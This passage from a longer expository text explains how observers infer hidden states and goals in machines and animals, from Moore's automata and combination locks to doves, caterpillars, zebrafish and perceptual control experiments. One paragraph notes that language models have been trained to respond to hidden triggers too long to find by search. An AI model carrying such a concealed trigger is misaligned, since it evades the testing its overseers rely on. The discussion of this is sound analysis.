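Moore also proved a converse result, that one long experiment on a single copy can identify a machine without a reset or a prior guess about which machine it is. The observer must know the possible inputs and outputs and the number of states, or at least an upper limit on it. Every pair of states must be distinguishable, and the machine must be able to get from any state to any other.

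This is because the list of possibilities is finite. For four states, two inputs and two outputs, there are 4⁸ × 2⁴ = 1,048,576 ways to fill in the table. The observer picks two tables that fit the record so far but describe different machines, then applies an input sequence for which the two tables give different outputs. The result rules out at least one of them. The observer repeats this until all the remaining tables describe the same machine. Every state must be reachable from every other because otherwise the machine might move to a state from which the observer could no longer reach the unexplored ones.

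The observer has to learn the limit on the number of states from something other than the experiment, perhaps the size of the memory chip or the price. A robot dog with a large enough counter would pass every test the observer designed for a dog with four states.

### The combination lock

A small machine can take a very long time to identify. Yannakakis illustrates this with a combination lock. Suppose a vending machine sells drinks normally until someone enters a particular six-digit code, then empties its cash drawer. The lock needs only seven states: six to record how many correct digits it has received in a row (from none to five) and one for "open".

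There are a million possible codes, so an inspector who tries a thousand different ones has a 0.1% chance of finding the right one. If the inspector began by thinking it 50% likely that the machine had such a code, they should still think it 49.97% likely after a thousand wrong guesses.

The inspector can save some typing if the lock responds to the last six digits regardless of what came before. Typing 1234567 then tries both 123456 and 234567, and a well-chosen string of 1,000,005 digits contains every code, whereas trying each code separately takes six million digits. If the lock clicked after each correct digit, the inspector could find the digits one at a time, in at most 60 tries. The ordinary lock's code is hard to find because its partly opened states give the same output as its closed one.

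Longer triggers make this kind of search infeasible. A trigger of 20 symbols drawn from a set of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possibilities. A device testing a trillion every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁰. A vocabulary of 50,000 symbols is realistic for a language model, and researchers have deliberately trained language models to respond to triggers.

These figures assume that only one sequence works and that the inspector has no idea which. Accidental faults often have more than one trigger. If one input in a thousand sets off a fault, a thousand random tests have about a 63% chance of finding it. People also choose memorable codes, so an inspector who knows the owner's birthday can improve the odds by trying it first.

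The vending machine's owner knows the code and can reveal the hidden behaviour in six keystrokes. The inspector doesn't know whether this kind of machine has a lock at all, so their problem is also one of identification rather than of finding the current state.

### Thresholds in continuous systems

Inputs can have a similar effect in systems whose states vary continuously. Suppose a horse has some present agitation, x₁, and a lasting fear of loud noises, x₂. The observer chooses the loudness of a noise, u, and measures the horse's restlessness, y:

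x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u(t) + g(u(t))x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t)

Let g(u) be 0 for any noise up to 10 and 1 for anything louder. Two calm horses, the first with a fear of 0 and the second with a fear of 6, both respond to a noise of 10 with a restlessness of 10, which then falls to 5 and 2.5. A noise of 11 produces a restlessness of 11 in the first horse and 17 in the second. The observer can then calculate the fear as x₂(0) = y(1) − 0.5y(0) − u(0), which for the second horse is 17 − 0 − 11 = 6.

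The result of the rank test depends on whether the noise is above the threshold. For quiet noises, the rows of the observability matrix are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so its rank is 1. For loud noises, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), so its rank is 2. Hermann and Krener call a system observable if, for every pair of states, some input makes the outputs differ. By their definition the horse is observable, even though quiet noises never reveal its fear.

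Hermann and Krener also point out that telling two states apart may take a long time, or may require driving the system far from where it began. They therefore define a local kind of observability that concerns only neighbouring states. Their clock hand has this property. They also have a counterpart to merging equivalent states. Merging the clock hand's positions that lie a full turn apart turns an endless line into a circle. But for continuous systems, merging doesn't always produce a smooth space on which the usual equations make sense. In an example they take from the mathematician Héctor Sussmann, it produces a circle with a ray attached.

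The horse's threshold is much easier to find than the vending machine's code, because the observer can make each noise a little louder than the last. Codes have no such order, so 123456 is no closer to opening the lock than any other wrong number.

The sharpness of the threshold also matters. Mathematicians call a system analytic if its equations use only functions such as polynomials, sines and exponentials, which can't be exactly flat over one stretch and then rise. In an analytic system, almost any input separates every pair of states that some input can separate. If the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(−3(u − 10))) replaced the threshold, the horse's fear would in theory show even in silence. But a fear of 6 would change its restlessness by less than a trillionth of a unit, which is too little to measure.

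An animal may have to supply the revealing input itself, by moving. *An observability result related to active sensing* (Sontag, Biswas and Cowan, 2022) models a fish that must work out its position from a sense that responds only to change. The output is y = γ(x)z, where x is position, z is velocity, and γ(x) is how steeply the stimulus changes there. If γ(x) = x, a fish moving at speed 1 senses 3 at position 3 and 5 at position 5. A fish at rest senses 0 in both places, and the linear test applied at rest classes its position as unobservable.

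Sontag and colleagues prove that movement can reveal the fish's position as long as γ does not repeat at regular intervals. They also prove that no controller relying only on this sense can bring the fish to rest at a chosen spot. A fish at rest senses nothing, so a controller that let it rest at that spot would also let it rest at others.

The model is based on a weakly electric fish, *Eigenmannia virescens*, which keeps its place inside a moving refuge while darting rapidly back and forth. It darts more in the dark, when it can't see the refuge. Sontag and colleagues suggest that it moves to sense where it is. The theorem shows only that a fish with this kind of sense would need to move, but the extra movement in the dark fits their explanation. An observer who assumed that the fish's only goal was to keep its place in the refuge would count every dart as a mistake.

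### Resets, copies and a look inside

An inspector with a thousand copies of the vending machine could try all one million codes in a thousand rounds. If the machine shut down after three wrong codes, a reset would let the search continue. Neither extra copies nor resets would help much against 10⁹⁴ possibilities.

Opening the machine could help a great deal. An engineer might find the code stored in memory, or trace the circuit back from the cash drawer and discover that the drawer depends on the keypad. The designer can make the code harder to find by storing only a scrambled version of it, as websites do with passwords. The engineer would then see that the machine checks for a code without learning what the code is. They might still be able to set the lock's state to "open" directly and watch the cash drawer, but only if they knew which part of the machine holds the state and could change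 it.

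## Hunger and thirst in doves

A dove deprived of food and water cannot eat and drink at the same time, so it has to do one first. In the 1970s David McFarland and his colleagues Richard Sibly and Alasdair Houston used such choices to study motivation, borrowing state-space methods that engineers had developed for machines. Hunger and thirst added together in the rat at the lever, but they compete in the dove, where an observer can measure one against the other.

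Biologists already had a mechanical picture of drives. *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics* (Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues, 2020) describes how Konrad Lorenz imagined a separate reservoir for each kind of behaviour. The reservoir slowly fills with an "energy" specific to that behaviour, and when the level passes a threshold, a valve opens and the animal acts. Later modellers used feedback loops to model the reservoirs and let the drives inhibit one another.

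### The dove as a point on a map

In the state-space approach, each causal factor has its own axis. A causal factor is anything that changes what the animal is inclined to do, whether internal, like a shortage of water, or external, like the sight of grain. With two factors, the animal's motivational state is a point on a plane.

If a dove needs 10 grams of grain and 6 millilitres of water before it wants no more of either, its state is the point (10, 6). (These figures, like those for the rat, are invented.) Eating lowers the first number, drinking lowers the second, and both rise again while the dove waits.

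At any point on the map, the dove has some tendency to eat and some tendency to drink, and it acts on the stronger one. McFarland and Sibly wrote in 1975 of a "behavioural final common path", where all the influences on an animal meet before it can act. If a missing gram of grain counts for as much as a missing millilitre of water, the dove eats when it is short of more grams of grain than millilitres of water, and drinks when it is short of fewer. The boundary between eating and drinking is then the diagonal line on which the two numbers are equal.

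An observer who sees the dove start to eat learns only which side of the line it is on. A dove at (5, 1) would have started to eat too. If the dove turns to the water after 4 grams, its food deficit must have started 4 higher than its water deficit, but that fits both (10, 6) and (5, 1). The observer can distinguish the two by letting the dove eat and drink until it stops, then adding up what it consumed. Like a pat on Moore's toy dog, this test changes the state it is meant to measure, but the observer can still work out the starting state from the totals.

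The accuracy of the sum depends on the model behind it. For example, dry grain probably makes a dove thirstier. If each gram adds 0.2 millilitres to the water deficit, a dove that ate 10 grams and drank 6 millilitres began with a water deficit of 4 millilitres, rather than the 6 it drank.

### Curves of equal tendency

The tendency to eat depends on how easy food is to get as well as on hunger. To find out how the two combine, an experimenter can use thirst as a counterweight. The dove now earns its grain by pecking a key, and the experimenter decides how many grains each peck delivers. Before every test the dove has the same water deficit, 5 millilitres, and the water is always equally easy to reach. For each payoff, the experimenter varies the food deficit until the dove is as likely to begin with the grain as with the water, then repeats the whole series with a water deficit of 10. The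 results might look like this:

| Grains per peck | Food deficit that balances 5 ml of thirst | Food deficit that balances 10 ml of thirst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 g | 20 g |
| 2 | 5 g | 10 g |
| 4 | 2.5 g | 5 g |
| 5 | 2 g | 4 g |

All the combinations in the middle column give the same tendency to eat, because each exactly balances the same thirst. On a graph of food deficit against payoff, they lie on an isocline, a curve that joins points of equal tendency as a contour line joins places of equal height. Here the isocline is a hyperbola, because the deficit times the payoff is always 10.

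The experimenter has found this curve without assigning numbers to hunger or thirst. Similarly, a grocer with a pair of scales but no weights can find several bags that each balance the same melon, and so learn that the bags weigh the same without knowing how much.

The right-hand column gives a second isocline, on which deficit times payoff is 20. The tendency to eat is stronger there, since it balances a stronger thirst, but the choices don't show how much stronger. It has doubled if the tendency equals deficit times payoff, or quadrupled if it equals the square of that product. A dove following either rule would make the same choices, provided the tendency to drink is transformed in the same way.

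We can't even conclude from the middle column that hunger and payoff multiply, because the logarithms of its numbers add up to a constant. For 5 grams and two grains per peck, the logarithms are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1, and for 10 grams and one grain they are 1 and 0. A psychologist who measured hunger by the logarithm of the deficit, and the attraction of the food by the logarithm of the payoff, would report that the two add. The only drawback is that a full dove would have a hunger of minus infinity, which may be a reason to prefer multiplication but doesn't change any prediction.

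A dove's choice shows only which of two tendencies is greater, so any rescaling that preserves their order fits the choices equally well. Observers can therefore redescribe the dove's drives more freely than the two psychologists could redescribe the rat's, because the psychologists could only mix hunger and thirst in fixed proportions.

Comparisons between animals are also ambiguous. Suppose a second dove, at two grains per peck, balances 5 millilitres of thirst with a food deficit of only 3 grams. It may feel each missing gram more keenly than the first dove does, or each missing millilitre less keenly. Its choices between grain and water can't distinguish these possibilities. Adding a third need, such as warmth, wouldn't help, since the doves may also differ in how much they mind the cold.

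Some conclusions from the isocline hold on any scale. For this dove, doubling the payoff makes up for halving the food deficit. That relation is between grams and grains, and it assumes nothing about how hunger feels or where the dove's brain represents it. The method could also exclude some rules for combining hunger and payoff. If a better payoff drew hungry doves to the key but put nearly full ones off, no relabelling of the axes would turn the two factors into a sum, because in a sum a given rise in payoff changes the tendency by the same amount at every level of hunger.

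### Why a dove doesn't alternate pecks and sips

A dove that always acted on the stronger tendency would keep switching between eating and drinking once it reached the diagonal, where hunger and thirst are equal. One peck of grain would leave it slightly thirstier than hungry, and one sip of water would leave it slightly hungrier than thirsty. Animals usually eat and drink in bouts instead.

Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues reproduce bouts by treating the motivational state as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for each activity. A growing need makes its valley deeper compared with the other. Random jolts, whose strength they call arousal, can knock the ball over the ridge. If position 0 stands for eating and 1 for drinking, the height of the landscape at position ρ is:

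V(ρ) = ρ²(1 − ρ)² + aρ² + b(1 − ρ)²

where a is the hunger drive and b the thirst drive. When both are 0.05, the landscape has a valley near 0.05 and another near 0.95. Without jolts, an animal that is already eating will go on eating, and one that is already drinking will go on drinking, although their needs are identical. If hunger stays at 0.05, thirst has to rise to about 0.14 before the eating valley disappears and the animal turns to the water.

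The food and water deficits no longer determine what the animal will do next, so anyone inferring its state has to include the position of the ball as well. An experimenter who plotted only the deficits would find that doves switch from eating to drinking along one line and from drinking to eating along another, and might attribute the gap between the lines to careless measurement.

In the simulations, thirstier animals switched to drinking sooner and kept drinking for longer, as experimenters have reported in real animals. A simulated robot whose food was in a cold place set out for the food and turned back several times before it was hungry enough to finish the trip. At higher arousal, the robot's motivational state sometimes jumped without a matching change in behaviour, so an observer would have missed the jump. The simulations show that the two-valley mechanism is enough to produce these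 patterns, but other mechanisms might produce them too.

### Automata and autonomous agents

The dove on the map follows a rule by which its state determines whether it eats or drinks. McFarland called an animal or machine that follows such a rule an automaton. In 1991 he defined motivation as whatever in the total state determines behaviour. This includes the dove's deficits and the payoff it has come to expect, but it includes the length of its tail feathers only if that affects what the dove does.

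In McFarland's scheme, an autonomous agent has some degree of self-control, and its motivational state includes a cognitive evaluation of the likely consequences of its possible actions. He argued that such an evaluation implies optimisation, since the agent must compare the consequences by some criterion. He distinguished autonomy from self-sufficiency, which an agent can have without being autonomous. For example, a robot that finds its own way to a charging point could be a simple automaton.

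McFarland and Bösser (1993), in *Intelligent Behaviour in Animals and Robots*, treat animals, people and robots as control systems that balance several tasks. The dove's map would also work for a bricklaying robot, with battery charge on one axis and unlaid bricks on the other. McFarland and Bösser define intelligent behaviour by its outcome, not its mechanism, so an outside observer can check for it. Autonomy is harder to check from outside because it depends on what happens before the agent acts.

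McFarland cited Kalman's 1963 paper when he set out his definition of motivation. The definition does not imply that part of an autonomous agent's state must be beyond outsiders' control or view, though the agent's self-government may suggest both. An employer can use wages to steer people because they weigh up the consequences of their actions, and wages change those consequences. The heater's register is hidden even though the heater evaluates nothing. Whether an agent's evaluations show in its behaviour depends on the agent and on what the observer can record.

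An experiment could give evidence that a dove evaluates the consequences of its actions. Two hungry doves peck a key for grain. One is an automaton with the rule "peck when hungry", and the other pecks because it expects grain and wants it. On ordinary days they behave identically. The experimenter then takes both doves away from the key, feeds them grain that makes them ill, and later returns them to the key, which now delivers nothing. The automaton should peck as much as before, while the dove that evaluates consequences should peck less.

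A sceptic can answer that the second dove is an automaton with a longer rule, "peck when hungry unless grain has lately made you ill". As with Moore's machines, the observer can rule this out only by assuming a limit on how many rules a dove can hold. But each new situation that the dove handles sensibly makes the rule-following account longer and less plausible.

### A caterpillar's hidden hunger

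An experimenter can't always arrange such neat choices, and may have only a long record of what an animal did. One way to infer motives from a record is to fit a hidden Markov model. The model has a few unseen states, with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and each state gives each behaviour a certain probability. A hungry animal will probably feed, but it may also pause, groom or walk about, so states and behaviours don't correspond one to one.

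In *A model for animal behaviour which incorporates feedback*, Zucchini and MacDonald (2009) apply a version of this method to caterpillars of the moth *Helicoverpa armigera*. They use "motivational state" in McFarland's sense, to mean an animal's combined physiological and perceptual state. Eight caterpillars in the last stage before pupation each lived alone, with food of constant composition, under constant light and temperature. Observers recorded every minute whether each caterpillar was feeding, for 1,132 minutes (almost 19 hours). One caterpillar ate its moulted skin first and didn't touch the food for 6.2 hours, so the analysis excludes it. The other seven each fed for between 126 and 316 minutes.

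An ordinary hidden Markov model would ignore the fact that eating reduces hunger. Zucchini and MacDonald therefore add a "nutrient level", N, which rises with each minute of feeding and otherwise fades:

N(t) = λX(t) + (1 − λ)N(t−1)

X(t) is 1 if the caterpillar is feeding at minute t and 0 if it isn't, and λ sets the speed of the change. For the first caterpillar the best estimate of λ is 0.027, which means that without food the level halves in about 25 minutes. The level then affects the chance of moving between two states, labelled "hungry" and "sated". If the first caterpillar is hungry, the probability that it is still hungry a minute later is:

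1 / (1 + e^(−(5.807 − 11.257N)))

This is 99% when N is 0.1 and 54% when N is 0.5. The caterpillar feeds in 94% of minutes in the hungry state and almost never in the sated state.

The nutrient level carries information about past meals that the states "hungry" and "sated" leave out. Two hungry caterpillars may be likely to behave differently next because one has just begun a meal and the other has nearly finished. Strictly speaking, the model is therefore not a hidden Markov model, because the hidden state contains everything relevant about the past only when combined with the nutrient level.

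### Reading a pause

The model gives the probability that a caterpillar is still hungry when it pauses feeding. Suppose the first caterpillar is certainly hungry and its nutrient level is 0.2. A minute later, it has a 97.2% chance of still being hungry and a 2.8% chance of being sated. A hungry caterpillar pauses 6.4% of the time and a sated one practically always, so if it isn't feeding at that minute, the two explanations have weights of 0.972 × 0.064 = 0.062 and 0.028 × 1 = 0.028. The probability that it is hungry is therefore 0.062 / (0.062 + 0.028), or about 69%.

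If the caterpillar doesn't feed in the next minute either, the probability drops to about 13%. If it does feed, an observer can be about 97% sure that it was hungry during the pause, since a sated caterpillar would have had to become hungry again almost at once. The best estimate of a past state therefore uses what happened both before and after it.

Zucchini and MacDonald ran a calculation of this kind to find the most likely sequence of states over the whole record. The first caterpillar fed in 58 unbroken runs averaging 5.4 minutes, which the model groups into 41 hungry spells averaging 8.1 minutes. Over all seven caterpillars, there were 23% fewer hungry spells than feeding runs, and the spells lasted 45% longer, so treating feeding and hunger as the same thing would have split many meals in two.

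### Whether the states are motives

Zucchini and MacDonald chose to begin with two states. They mention more only as a possible extension, and warn that the number of transition probabilities grows quickly, from two with two states to six with three. The record therefore doesn't show that caterpillars have exactly two motivational states.

Some evidence suggests that the two states represent something real. In all seven caterpillars, a higher nutrient level made a hungry spell more likely to end and a sated spell more likely to continue, as one would expect of hunger, although the fitting did not force this result. Zucchini and MacDonald also checked whether the model's feeding probability for each minute agreed with what the caterpillar did, and found no significant disagreement for six of the seven. The seventh ate nothing for more than two hours at the end, which was quite unlike its earlier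 behaviour, and they judged the model unsatisfactory for it. This kind of check can expose a bad model, but another model with different hidden states might also have passed it.

The model's labels may mean little. It puts every caterpillar in the sated state at the start of the experiment. Zucchini and MacDonald explain that a newly moulted insect can't use its mouthparts until they harden, and so behaves as if it were sated. Such a caterpillar may badly need food. In the model, "sated" means only "unlikely to feed at the moment", so it covers both an animal that has had enough and one that can't chew.

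Zucchini and MacDonald accept this. They call the two labels an artefact of the model and suggest that one could instead define the states by the probability of feeding, say 0.9 and 0.1. States defined this way would still meet McFarland's definition of motivation, because they help determine behaviour, but they wouldn't meet the everyday definition of hunger as a need for food.

The model calculates the nutrient level entirely from the feeding record, and nobody measured it. Zucchini and MacDonald expect it to correspond roughly to nutrients in the blood, which blood samples could test. If the two rose and fell together, there would be better reason to call the model's hungry state hunger. Otherwise, the model might still predict meals well, but for some other reason, such as the filling and emptying of the gut.

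It is also unclear how far the caterpillars share one mechanism. Zucchini and MacDonald compared five models of the whole group, using two standard criteria that weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters. In the model that scored best on one criterion, the caterpillars share only their probabilities of feeding in each state. In the model that scored best on the other, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, they share everything except how fast the nutrient level changes.

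### Recording the state in the brain

Early control-theory models of motivation reproduced many features of animal behaviour, but Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues note that they were difficult to map directly onto neural systems. Researchers can now look for internal states in the brain itself. They often study zebrafish larvae, which are small and transparent enough for a microscope to record activity across the whole brain.

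In 2020 Marques and colleagues published recordings of foraging fish larvae. According to *From perception to behavior*, a review of how these larvae hunt, they found that the larvae alternate between exploration and exploitation, with a full cycle taking roughly 20 minutes. During exploitation, a larva hunts repeatedly and usually succeeds. Nothing obvious in its surroundings sets the rhythm. Neurons in the dorsal raphe, a region near the base of the brain, become active shortly before each change and appear to drive it. These neurons release serotonin, a chemical that alters how other neurons respond.

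An observer with these recordings can predict a change of state before it appears in the fish's behaviour. Outside events can also partly influence the state. A change in the light can interrupt the cycle, and a successful catch can prolong exploitation. The state fits McFarland's definition of motivation well. But according to the review, the purpose of the cycle is still unknown, so even a recording of the whole brain has not shown what the larva gains by switching.

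*Uncovering multiscale structure in the variability of larval zebrafish navigation* infers similar states from movement alone, in a large population of larvae. The fish tend to cruise quickly in the light. In the dark they mostly wander, alternating about 8 seconds of wandering with about 4 seconds of cruising for around half an hour. These movements can show which state a fish is in, but not which cells keep it there.

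The recordings have not shown a separate set of cells for each motive. *Researchers propose a dynamical systems view of internal brain states across species* (Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, 2022) describes a review in which Jennifer Li and Drew Robson argue that there is no simple one-to-one match between behavioural states and groups of neurons that release chemicals like serotonin. Several of these chemical systems act on one another, and Li and Robson describe each behavioural state as a point in a space with many dimensions, connected to the others by paths. This space is much like McFarland's map, but its axes are the activity of chemical systems instead of grams of grain.

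A complete recording of neural activity also doesn't show what each neuron's activity represents. *Whole-brain neural substrates of behavioral variability in the larval zebrafish* reports that information about behaviour is highly mixed throughout populations of neurons that also process sensory and other information. For example, the activity that biased a larva to turn left or right was spread across the brain, beyond the circuit already known to control spontaneous turns. An observer who can see every neuron still has to work out which combination of them matters, as the two psychologists did with the rat's drives.

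Thirst has similarly wide effects in mice. Neuroscientists recorded from many regions of the mouse brain and compared the responses to the same sensory cue when an animal was thirsty and when it had drunk its fill. They concluded that a motivational state sets the initial conditions from which the whole brain turns sensory input into behaviour. In the heated room example, the cue corresponds to the input and thirst to part of the initial state, x(0).

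Recordings alone can't establish that an internal state causes behaviour, because the recorded activity might only accompany the real cause. Experimenters have to change the state to show this. The February 2026 preprint *Astrocyte-induced internal state transitions reshape brainwide sensory, integrative, and motor computations* reports such an intervention in animals whose swimming didn't move them forward. As they kept swimming in vain, calcium rose in their astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, and activity changed across the brain. The largest changes came in the stages between sensing and moving, where the memory of recent stimuli collapsed. As the state wore off, responses to stimuli grew stronger, the inhibition of movement weakened, and the animals could start to swim again. The experimenters found that the astrocyte activity was both necessary and sufficient for the changes,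 so a recording of every neuron would have captured the change of state but missed the cells that caused it.

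## A control loop whose goal does not show in its responses

An experimenter who disturbs an animal and measures its response can end up measuring the animal's surroundings. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, William Powers (1978) argued that this happens whenever an agent holds some variable steady, because the agent then has to do whatever its environment requires to cancel the disturbance. The agent holds the variable at a reference value, like the setting of a thermostat. In an organism, Powers also calls this value a "purpose".

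### Why the agent drops out of the equation

Suppose a person uses a handle to keep a dot at the centre of a screen while a computer pushes the dot up and down. Let q be the dot's height above the centre in millimetres, o the angle of the handle in degrees, and d the height the dot would have if nobody touched the handle. Each degree of the handle moves the dot by f millimetres, so:

q = f·o + d

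The person wants the dot at height r, and moves the handle in proportion to the difference between r and what they see:

o = G(r − q)

G is the person's gain, meaning how strongly they react to an error, and f is a fact about the equipment. Both equations hold at once, because the handle affects the dot while the dot affects the handle. Substituting the first into the second gives o = G(r − f·o − d), and collecting the terms in o gives:

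o = G(r − d) / (1 + Gf)

If the person wants the dot at the centre (r = 0) and the computer pushes it up by 10 millimetres (d = 10), the results are:

| Person's gain, G | Effect of the handle, f | Action, o | Height of the dot, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | −4.975 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 2 | −4.950 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 4 | −2.494 | 0.025 |

Replacing the person with someone who reacts half as strongly changes the action by 0.5%, but doubling the handle's effect halves the action.

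When Gf is much larger than 1, the 1 in the formula hardly matters and G cancels, leaving o ≈ (r − d)/f. Richard Marken derives the same approximation in *The Study of Living Control Systems*. A graph of the action against the disturbance is then a line with slope −1/f, which depends only on the equipment. The reference value only moves the line up or down, so an experimenter who records only changes from a baseline loses r as well, just as subtracting one rat's lever count from another's removed the effect of thirst.

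Powers calls it a "behavioral illusion" to treat that slope as a fact about the agent. He gives the example of a bird that has eyes fixed in its head and turns its head to follow a bug. The head turns by exactly the angle the bug moves, because the geometry of sight requires this of any bird that keeps the bug's image in the middle of its eye. The match suggests a precisely calibrated nervous system, but the graph would look the same if the nervous system were crude and changed from day to day.

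### Tracking a dot

Powers tested this with practised volunteers, who used a control stick to move a short bar of light up and down a screen. A computer set the bar's height by adding the stick's position to a slowly varying random number, the disturbance. The volunteers could see the bar but not the disturbance. In runs of about a minute, they kept the bar's root-mean-square distance from its target to about 2% of the screen's full scale. The stick's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. The volunteers did equally well when Powers asked them to hold the bar at another height of their own choosing.

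He then changed the program so that the stick had up to three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as at the centre. Most volunteers noticed no difference, and the error stayed at about 2%. But the graph of stick position against disturbance changed from a straight line to a curve. Powers had calculated that curve beforehand from the new program alone. A psychologist who didn't know about the program might have reported it as a law of human movement.

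The correlations from these experiments are also misleading. The stick's position usually correlated above 0.99 in absolute value with the disturbance, which the volunteers couldn't see, and below 0.1 with the bar, which they could. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, found the same pattern in a simulated controller whose action changes at a rate proportional to the error. The correlation between disturbance and action was −0.999, although the disturbance affects the action only through the controlled variable. That variable's correlation was 0.043 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the action, both small enough to be due to chance. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that a cause correlates with its effect. On this data, they would miss both the disturbance's effect on the controlled variable and that variable's effect on the action.

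### The test for the controlled variable

The observer can learn more by looking for a variable that stays steady when it would be expected to change. *To Mix or Not To Mix* describes how to do this with the test for the controlled variable. The observer guesses which variable the agent is controlling and applies disturbances that would move it if the agent did nothing. If the variable moves as predicted, the observer rejects the guess and tries another. If the agent cancels most of the effect, the observer keeps the guess. Powers adds that the observer should then block the agent's view of the variable, since the agent must sense it to control it.

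Powers demonstrated the test with four bars, each with its own random disturbance. The stick raised the first and third bars while lowering the second and fourth. Volunteers chose one bar to hold still, and Powers compared how much each bar moved with how much it would have moved if the stick and the disturbances had been unrelated. On his scale, 0 means no control and negative numbers mean the person is stabilising the bar. The chosen bar typically scored between −4 and −9, and the others between −1 and 1. The volunteer lost control of the chosen bar when Powers covered it with a strip of cardboard, but covering the others made no difference.

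Once the observer knows which variable the agent controls, the reference value is easy to find. Suppose the person with the handle secretly wants the dot 5 millimetres above the centre, with G at 100 and f at 2. The dot sits at 4.975 millimetres without a disturbance and at 5.025 with a disturbance of 10, so measuring the dot's height gives r to within a fortieth of a millimetre.

If the gain is low, the observer can instead look for the disturbance that makes the agent stop acting. In the formula, o is zero when d equals r, whatever the values of G and f. Powers recommends this method for animals working for food. In an invented example, a rat keeps its supply at 60 pellets an hour and has to press a lever 10 times for each pellet, so it presses 600 times an hour. If the experimenter adds 45 free pellets an hour, the rat should press 150 times to earn the other 15. At 60 free pellets it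 should stop, which reveals the reference value. Powers also predicts that if each pellet takes 20 presses, the rat will press 1,200 times an hour, and he says that animals do work faster as the number of presses per pellet rises. That can't continue indefinitely, because a rat can press only so fast.

The observer can read r in this way but can't set it directly. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, treats this as the chief difference between organisms and the control systems that people build. A householder sets the thermostat, but an experimenter can change an animal's reference values only indirectly, for example by depriving it of something it needs. Changing a reference value is easier with a cooperative person, as Powers found when he asked his volunteers to hold the bar somewhere else.

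### When the test fails

The test can't separate two variables that always move together. If the computer plays a tone whose pitch rises and falls with the dot, the observer can't tell whether the person is holding the dot or the pitch steady, because any disturbance to one also disturbs the other. To find out, the observer has to turn off the sound or change the pitch without moving the dot.

The observer's list may also leave out the variable that the agent is controlling. Some of Powers's volunteers kept two bars level with each other while both wandered up and down. Testing each bar separately would have suggested that the volunteers weren't controlling anything.

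Without a disturbance, an observer can't test whether behaviour has a purpose. Marken retells William James's comparison between Romeo, who moves towards Juliet, and iron filings, which move towards a magnet. If nothing is in the way, their paths don't show which of them has a purpose. When a card blocks the filings, they stop against it, but when a wall blocks Romeo, he finds a way over it.

Some systems oppose a disturbance purely passively. A ball in a bowl rolls back when someone pushes it and lets go, but under a steady push it stays off centre by an amount proportional to the force. Kennaway's controller uses a supply of energy to return its variable to the reference value even while the disturbance continues. The difference is less clear for a controller like the one in the equations above, which always leaves a small error.

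### Guessing the goal of a person with a pen

Willett, Marken and colleagues (*Control blindness*, 2017) studied how well people infer a goal just by watching. They showed a 32-second video of two people drawing on a whiteboard with pens held inside opposite loops of a knotted rubber band. The person on the left had been told to keep the knot over a dot, and so had to compensate for the other person's movements by moving in the opposite direction.

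None of the 102 viewers in the first study named this goal. Many thought that the person on the left was drawing something, and one suggested two kangaroos boxing. In an online study that mentioned the knot in its instructions, 26 of 203 newcomers to the demonstration gave the right answer. In a third study, five of the 40 viewers asked to watch the knot closely were right, as were four of the 39 asked to watch the pen, so looking at the controlled variable didn't help much.

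The setting probably encouraged some of the mistakes, since people who hold pens at a whiteboard are usually drawing. Other viewers answered that the person on the left was doing the opposite of the person on the right. That answer was wrong, but it fits the video nearly as well as the real goal, keeping the knot over the dot, because the two goals require almost the same movements. An experimenter could tell the two goals apart by making the left loop twice as stiff as the right one. The person on the left would then move half as far as the other person if they were keeping the knot over the dot, but equally far if they were copying in reverse.

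### Rats that keep their distance

Animals disturb one another without an experimenter's help. When one rat tries to steal another's food, the eater swerves away. Earlier researchers thought that the eater chose the angle of its swerve according to the food and the thief. In *Behavioral Variability in the Service of Constancy*, Bell (2014) describes how she and Sergio Pellis tested whether the eater instead swerves as far as it needs to keep a minimum distance between the two animals.

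They filmed seven rats, each with a larger and a smaller cagemate and with two foods that take different times to eat, banana pellets and dried beans. They measured 36 dodges for nearly every rat. If a rat is controlling its distance from the thief, that distance should vary less than the swerve, and only the swerve should depend on the thief's movements. The distance varied less in all seven rats, with a standard deviation averaging 31% of its mean, compared with 41% for the angle of the swerve. The angle the thief moved through correlated at 0.45 with the eater's swerve and at −0.06 with the distance.

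These results support the distance rule, but much less strongly than Powers's results support control of the bar. A correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80% of the variation in the swerves unexplained. In one rat, the thief's movement correlated almost as strongly with the distance (−0.21) as with the swerve (0.22). The thieves also moved freely, so Bell and Pellis couldn't choose the disturbances that would best distinguish control of the distance between the animals' noses from control of, say, the distance between the thief and the food.

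Later experiments changed what the rats could sense or how they were reared. Rats with shaved whiskers dodged normally. Rats that could use neither whiskers nor sight still controlled the distance but kept it shorter, which Bell attributes to their noticing the thief later. Rats reared alone kept a greater distance than usual, and Bell thinks their reference value, r, had changed. The distance alone can't establish either explanation. If an animal senses k times the true distance, it will hold the true distance at r/k, so doubling r has the same effect as halving k. Bell's explanations are plausible because she knew what she had done to each group.

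Crickets also protect their food by keeping a distance from the thief, although their ancestors separated from those of rats about 500 million years ago. Bell reproduced both animals' dodging in a simulation where the eater's only rule is to move at random whenever the thief is too close. The simulated eater makes no predictions and has no plan, so a rat's skilful-looking dodges are poor evidence that it predicts or plans.

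Play fighting can be analysed in a similar way. According to *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats*, the attacker aims for the nape of the other's neck in around 90% of playful attacks. *Oppositions, joints, and targets* describes Djungarian hamsters that aim for the partner's mouth. Wherever on the back an attacker first makes contact, it almost always shifts forward towards the mouth, and only the partner's defence stops it from getting there. The attacker takes different routes towards the same end point, as Romeo does with the wall.

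Pellis and Bell (2011), in *Closing the circle between perceptions and behavior*, use this approach to separate motives from other causes of behaviour. Young male and female rats differ in how often they start play and in the movements they prefer while playing. Pellis and Bell attribute the first difference to motivation and the second to differences in the animals' senses and motor systems. An observer who counted movements without asking what they achieved might have attributed both to motivation.

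### Can engineers see the gain after all?

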